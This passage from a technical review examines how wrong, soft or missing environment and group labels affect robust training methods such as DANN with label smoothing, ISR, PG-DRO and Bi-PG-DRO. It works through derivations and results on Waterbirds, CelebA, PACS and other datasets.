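The steep decline also suits the paper's argument, since its own method, Rank2Replace, trains without environment labels. A vision-language model ranks the regions of each image by their relevance to the task, and during training the method replaces every region except the top one with a region from another image. Rank2Replace reached a worst-group accuracy of 65.3%, higher than all five methods under every label condition. But adding IRM with Qwen3-VL's labels raised accuracy on this measure to 72.7%, so imperfect environment labels, and the balanced sampling based on them, were still useful to a model that had already learned to rely less on the background.

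### Other experiments with wrong group labels

In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) studied methods that refit only a network's last layer after rebalancing the groups, either by discarding examples until the groups are equal or by giving small groups more weight. They similarly showed, in theory and in experiments, that noise in the environment labels lowers the worst-group accuracy of both. Their own method, RAD, needs no supplied environment labels. On several public datasets, it outperformed the best methods that do need them once 5% of the training labels were wrong.

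This comparison between methods covers only one noise level, so it doesn't give a slope to set beside IRM's. But at 5% noise, half the examples assigned to each minority group in Waterbirds don't belong there. Such a low rate could therefore plausibly reverse a ranking of methods.

Fairness research has the same problem when a model must treat groups such as races equally but the records of group membership contain errors. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, trained linear classifiers on the Adult census data and on data about credit-card customers. They required each group's true positive rate to be no more than a small margin below the overall rate. For the credit data, they also required each group's false positive rate to be no more than a small margin above the overall rate. They then changed the recorded group of between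 10% and 50% of the people at random.

When trained with the true groups, the classifier for Adult met the requirement with an error rate of 14.6%, compared with 14.5% for a classifier without the constraint. When trained with the wrong groups, it still met the requirement on the labelled groups, and its error rate hardly changed. But its violations on the true groups grew as the noise increased, and here too overall accuracy did not reveal the problem.

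Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on the violation. Let $p_j$ be the distribution of examples in true group $j$ and $\hat p_j$ the distribution in the group labelled $j$. The total variation distance between them, $TV(p_j, \hat p_j)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If a model meets a rate-based constraint on the labelled group, it can violate the same constraint on the true group by at most this distance. When the errors leave the group's size unchanged, the distance is no greater than the share of its members with wrong labels:

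$$TV(p_j, \hat p_j) \le P(\hat G \neq G \mid G = j).$$

Randomly flipping 10% of the environment labels in Waterbirds violates the size condition, because the group "waterbirds on land" grows from 56 images to about 156. If every image reveals its background, the distance is therefore about 0.68 rather than 0.10. A classifier that uses only the background reaches this limit exactly, because it would be right on 68% of the labelled group and on none of the real waterbirds on land.

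The result helps explain why the same error rate can do almost no harm in one dataset and severe harm in another. The quantity to estimate is the share of images in the smallest group that were wrongly assigned to it, and a practitioner can estimate it by checking a few dozen of the group's images by hand.

Wang and colleagues propose a correction that needs a small extra dataset recording both the true and the noisy group. They use it to estimate what share of each labelled group belongs to each true group. They then require the model to meet the constraint under every assignment of people to true groups that is consistent with those shares. On Adult, this kept the average violation at or close to zero at every noise level. The error rate rose from 14.8% at 10% noise to 21.8% at 50%, because less informative labels are consistent with more assignments, and the model has to meet the constraint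 under all of them.

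## Soft and missing environment labels

Most of the experiments with wrong labels so far gave each training example one environment label and treated it as certain. Alternatively, a soft label can give a probability for each environment, or annotators can label only the examples they are sure of. Both options can reduce the harm from errors, but a soft label can also do the same damage as a randomly flipped label.

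### Smoothing the discriminator's targets

In domain-adversarial training, often abbreviated to DANN, the discriminator's usual target is 1 for the recorded environment and 0 for the others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training*, propose environment label smoothing, which lowers the first target to $\gamma$ and divides the rest equally among the other environments. With $M$ environments, the discriminator's loss on an example labelled $e$ is

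$$-\gamma \log D_e(\Phi(x)) \;-\; \frac{1-\gamma}{M-1}\sum_{j \neq e} \log D_j(\Phi(x)),$$

where $D_j$ is the probability it gives to environment $j$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DANN. At $\gamma = 1/M$, every environment has the same target, so the labels have no effect and training behaves like ERM.

One reason to smooth environment labels is to keep the discriminator from becoming overconfident. Cross-entropy with a target of 1 reaches zero only when the predicted probability is exactly 1, so a discriminator that already classifies every example correctly can still lower its loss by making its predictions more extreme. Very confident discriminators produce oscillating gradients, which make the main network hard to train. With two environments and a smoothed target of $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of the labeled environment is 0.9, and any further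 confidence raises it.

The other reason is that some images do not show which environment they came from. VLCS combines four collections of photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, and many of the pictures could have come from any of the four. The labels of these pictures are correct, but a discriminator can predict them only by memorizing the pictures. For three training collections, Zhang and colleagues illustrate smoothing with a target of 0.8 for the recorded collection and 0.1 for each of the other two.

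They also argue that smoothing helps when the features of two environments do not overlap at all. An ideal discriminator then separates the environments perfectly and passes no gradient to the main network. In theory, smoothing does not change this, because the ideal discriminator would output $\gamma$ for one environment and $1-\gamma$ for the other wherever their features lay, so the gradient would still be zero. Any benefit must come from how real discriminators differ from the ideal one.

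### Random errors already smooth the labels

Suppose there are two environments and a share $h$ of the labels flip at random. The target for an example's true environment is $\gamma$ if its label is right and $1-\gamma$ if it is wrong, so the average target is

$$(1-h)\gamma + h(1-\gamma) = h + (1-2h)\gamma.$$

Let $\gamma^*$ be the best setting when all the labels are correct. Noisy labels give the same average target if

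$$\gamma = \frac{\gamma^* - h}{1-2h}.$$

Zhang and colleagues derive this formula by splitting the noisy loss into two terms. The first is the loss with correct labels and the best smoothing. The second rewards the discriminator for choosing the wrong environment, and its weight, $\gamma^* - \gamma - h + 2\gamma h$, is zero when $\gamma$ is set by the formula. The table gives the result for $\gamma^* = 0.8$.

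| Labels flipped | Average target with hard labels | $\gamma$ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.875 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.25 |

The formula prescribes less smoothing for noisier labels, because random errors already soften the average target. When 20% of the labels are wrong, hard labels already have the ideal average of 0.8. Above 20%, the formula gives invalid probabilities as targets, greater than 1 for the recorded environment and less than 0 for the other.

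In general, the limit is $h = 1-\gamma^*$. Beyond it, smoothing increases the weight of the unwanted term. If hard labels work best when they are all correct ($\gamma^* = 1$), smoothing cannot correct for any noise. Zhang and colleagues state that a proper choice of $\gamma$ can reduce or even eliminate the effect of noisy labels, but their formula supports this only up to the limit.

The calculation uses averages, as if the data were unlimited. In a real dataset, each image has one fixed label, and a large discriminator can memorize the wrong labels. Smoothing limits its confidence in those labels, which could help even at noise levels where the formula gives zero smoothing.

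### Experiments with wrong and random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested noisy environment labels on PACS, holding out the photographs and training on art, cartoons and sketches. They kept the correct labels for part of the training set and gave the rest wrong ones. When only 20% of the labels were correct, DANN with smoothing beat ordinary DANN by more than five percentage points. In another test, they divided the images into environments at random. DANN with smoothing again led by a large margin, and its accuracy did not fall much in either test.

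These labels contained almost no information about the environments. With three sources, random guesses would be right a third of the time. If the sources were equally large and the errors evenly spread, labels that were 20% correct would carry about 0.04 nats of information, compared with 1.10 for correct labels and none for a random partition. Smoothing therefore can't have helped the network find the real environments. It probably limited the harm from a discriminator that had memorized arbitrary labels, especially since the discriminator took five training steps for each step of the main network.

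The environment labels also didn't improve accuracy on the photographs, even when they were all correct. Accuracy was then 97.6% for ERM, 96.3% for DANN and 97.1% for DANN with smoothing. Label noise therefore had no benefit to remove, and a method that ignored the labels completely would have looked perfectly robust in this test. The stable accuracy is good evidence that smoothing makes DANN less fragile, but it doesn't show whether smoothing can preserve a useful environment signal when labels are wrong.

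Another PACS result supports the same conclusion. Gradually lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to $1/M$ during training worked at least as well as the best fixed value, even though the labels have no effect once $\gamma$ reaches $1/M$.

The next table gives results with the supplied labels on six datasets, in percent.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | DANN | DANN with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, average accuracy | 87.2 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
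| VLCS, average accuracy | 77.8 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 61.7 | 66.0 |
| RxRx1 (images of cells), accuracy | 29.9 | 19.2 | 21.2 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules), average precision | 27.2 | 14.1 | 17.2 |
| Spurious-Fourier (artificial signals), accuracy | 9.3 | 11.1 | 15.6 |

Smoothing improved DANN on all six. On VLCS and CivilComments, DANN already beat ERM, so smoothing added to what seems to be a real gain from the environment labels. On the cell and molecule data, smoothing recovered only a small part of what DANN had lost relative to ERM.

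Spurious-Fourier has the same structure as Coloured MNIST, and its shortcut agrees with the label at the same rates. According to the paper's text, smoothing beats all the baselines there, but the paper's table gives 57.6% for IRM. An ordinary discriminator is not given the class, so it can detect little when environments differ mainly in how a feature relates to the class.

On PACS and VLCS, Zhang and colleagues selected models using validation data from the test environment. This makes the scores optimistic and means the search could settle on a $\gamma$ close to $1/M$ wherever the environment labels did not help.

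The best $\gamma$ was higher for VLCS than for PACS, whose image styles are easy to tell apart. The noise formula would predict this if indistinguishable images act like wrong labels. But the result fits poorly with the original motivation for smoothing, which used VLCS as the example of a dataset that needs it.

### Learning from a tenth of the labels

Leaving doubtful examples unlabelled avoids false labels but leaves less data to learn from. Invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR), by Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, can work with few labels because it uses them only to find which directions in feature space are spurious. The simpler version, ISR-Mean, has four steps:

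1. Train a network as usual and take the features from its hidden layers.
2. Average the features of one class separately in each environment.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these averages differ.
4. Remove those directions and fit a new linear classifier to the remaining features with ERM.

In Waterbirds, a landbird looks much the same on land and on water, so the difference between landbirds' average features in the two settings should come mostly from the background. ISR compares features within a single class, so it can use the background labels, which give IRM nothing to compare.

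Two environments give ISR-Mean only one direction to remove. ISR-Cov compares the covariance matrices of the features instead. If the spurious features vary by different amounts in two environments, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, then

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,BB^{\top},$$

where $B$ maps the spurious features to the observed ones. The invariant features cancel out, so two environments are enough to find every spurious direction. The proofs for both versions assume normally distributed features that combine linearly, which a neural network's features satisfy only approximately.

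Wang and colleagues applied both versions to ERM models trained on Waterbirds and removed environment labels at random:

| Environment labels available | Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 62.9% |
| 10% | ISR-Mean | 73.4% |
| 100% | ISR-Mean | 76.1% |
| 50% | ISR-Cov | 80.9% |
| 100% | ISR-Cov | 82.5% |

With a tenth of the environment labels, ISR-Mean gained 10.5 points over ERM, about 80% of its gain with all the labels. A random tenth of the training set has about 480 images, including about six waterbirds on land and 18 landbirds on water. A network could easily memorize so few images, but they are enough for a rough estimate of an average. The final classifier doesn't need environment labels, so it can be trained on the whole training set.

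The experiment used annotation beyond the 10%, because Wang and colleagues stopped training each ERM model when its worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest. ISR was also less accurate than group DRO, which reached 90.8% in the same study with every label. Replacing the last layer of the group DRO model with ISR-Cov's classifier raised that to only 91.0%.

### A few correct labels or many noisy ones

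Wang and colleagues removed labels but did not corrupt them. We can still estimate how missing and corrupted labels compare for a method like ISR-Mean by working out how precisely we can measure the difference between two averages with each set of labels.

Random flips mix the two groups of images. The measured difference shrinks, but it keeps the same direction, so with unlimited data ISR-Mean would still remove the right feature. With limited data, the smaller difference is harder to distinguish from chance. With $m$ again for the share of a class on the unusual background, let $q = m(1-h) + (1-m)h$ be the share labelled that way after the flips. If the images within each group vary much more than the averages differ, a full set of noisy labels is about as precise as correct labels on a random share

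$$r = \frac{(1-2h)^2\, m(1-m)}{q(1-q)}$$

of the images. The table gives this share for Waterbirds and for a dataset in which half of each class appears on each background.

| Labels flipped | Waterbirds ($m = 5\%$) | Balanced data ($m = 50\%$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 81% |
| 10% | 25% | 64% |
| 20% | 10% | 36% |
| 30% | 3% | 16% |

For Waterbirds, 480 correct labels are about as useful as the full set of 4,795 labels with 20% errors. They are clearly more useful than the full set with 30% errors, but less useful than the full set with 10% errors. On balanced data, even a full set with 30% errors would be slightly more useful than a correctly labeled set one-tenth the size.

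Systematic errors could strengthen the case for a small clean set. If an annotator's mistakes depend on the bird, they can change the direction of the difference as well as its size, and more labels of the same kind would not correct this bias. Omitting labels at random only makes the estimate less precise.

### Predicting the missing labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so labels for a tenth of them are not enough on their own. Pseudo-labelling trains a second model, here called the labeller, on a small annotated set to predict the missing environment labels. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), a 2022 method, assigns each training example to its most likely group and then runs group DRO.

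In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, Ghosal and Li (2023) keep the labeller's probabilities. If the labeller gives a landbird beside a lake a 60% chance of being on land, the image counts as 0.6 of an example in one group and 0.4 in another. With $p_i(e)$ for the probability that example $i$ belongs to environment $e$, their method, PG-DRO, solves

$$\min_f \max_{(y,e)} \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_{y,e}} \sum_{i:\,y_i = y} p_i(e)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_{y,e}}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_{y,e} = \sum_{i:\,y_i = y} p_i(e).$$

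If every probability is 0 or 1, this is group DRO with the group-size adjustment. EIIL also uses soft assignments, but only during its search.

Ghosal and Li compared hard and soft labels from three kinds of labeller. The supervised one learned only from group-labelled validation images, the semi-supervised one also used unlabelled training images, and the zero-shot one needed no annotated examples. The figures are worst-group accuracies (%).

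| Labeller | Validation labels used | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, soft | CelebA, hard | CelebA, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | All | 88.0 | 91.0 | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Supervised | 5% | 87.5 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| Semi-supervised | All | 89.0 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Semi-supervised | 5% | 87.1 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| Zero-shot | None | 87.6 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 88.8 |

Group DRO with the supplied labels scored 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA. With 5% of the validation labels, the supervised labeller came close to this on Waterbirds and slightly exceeded it on CelebA. For CelebA, that 5% is 988 images, while the training set that the labeller labelled has 162,770.

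Soft labels did at least as well as hard ones in all ten comparisons, with an average gain of 1.6 points. The hard-label figures for the semi-supervised labeller are identical to SSA's published results, so those four comparisons may partly reflect other differences between the two studies. Ghosal and Li selected their models by worst-group validation accuracy, so even the zero-shot runs probably depended on some group labels.

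A simulation by Ghosal and Li suggests why soft labels help. They generated 4,000 training points, 95% of them in the majority groups, and trained a labeller on 100 annotated points. The labeller's predictions could be uncertain for minority points, and hard labels put some of these points entirely in the wrong group. The final classifier relied more on the invariant feature with soft labels than with hard ones.

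This advantage depends on the labeller being unsure about the examples it might get wrong. Suppose it gave every waterbird on water a 5% chance of being on land. Hard labels for these images would all be correct, but soft labels would add the equivalent of 53 images to the group "waterbirds on land", about as many as the group really contains. This would dilute the group as much as flipping 5% of the labels at random. Smoothing every label by the same amount may stabilise DANN's discriminator, but in group DRO it would have the same average effect as adding label noise.

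### Training the labeller to be useful

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, train the labeller to improve the classifier's performance rather than to match the annotations. Their method, Bi-PG-DRO, solves two nested problems. The inner problem fits the last layer of a network using soft groups, as PG-DRO does. The outer problem adjusts the labeller to lower the resulting classifier's worst-group loss on a small group-labelled validation set. A penalty keeps the overall proportions of the predicted groups close to those in the annotated sample, but no term requires individual predictions to be correct.

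They tested it on versions of three datasets in which the minority group itself changes. In CelebA, for example, the blond men wear glasses only in the test set. The group-labelled examples made up 5% of the validation data for Coloured MNIST, 15% for CelebA and 3% for CivilComments. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%).

| Method | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.6 | 25.0 | 36.8 |
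| XRM with group DRO | 68.8 | 51.4 | 25.9 |
| SSA | 70.0 | 58.6 | 27.4 |
| PG-DRO | 64.3 | 66.7 | 16.1 |
| Nested training, labeller also fitted to the annotation | 69.5 | 73.3 | 65.0 |
| Nested training, group proportions only | 71.0 | 73.3 | 68.0 |
| Bi-PG-DRO | 71.7 | 76.7 | 68.2 |

The two rows above Bi-PG-DRO differ only in what the labeller learns from the annotated examples. Fitting the labeller to the examples' labels worked no better than keeping the group proportions right, which supports Shen and colleagues' claim that the labeller need not be very accurate. Bi-PG-DRO also learns how far group DRO may depart from equal group weights, which accounts for its further gain of up to 3.4 points.

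The larger gains over PG-DRO are harder to interpret. The outer problem trains both the labeller and the whole feature network on the group-labelled validation examples, so worst-group performance could improve even if the soft groups did not. This may explain much of the 50-point gain on CivilComments. On Coloured MNIST, the rotation that changes the minority group appears in both the validation and test sets, which favours any method that trains on validation data. Repeating the nested training with a fixed labeller would show how much the learned groups contribute.
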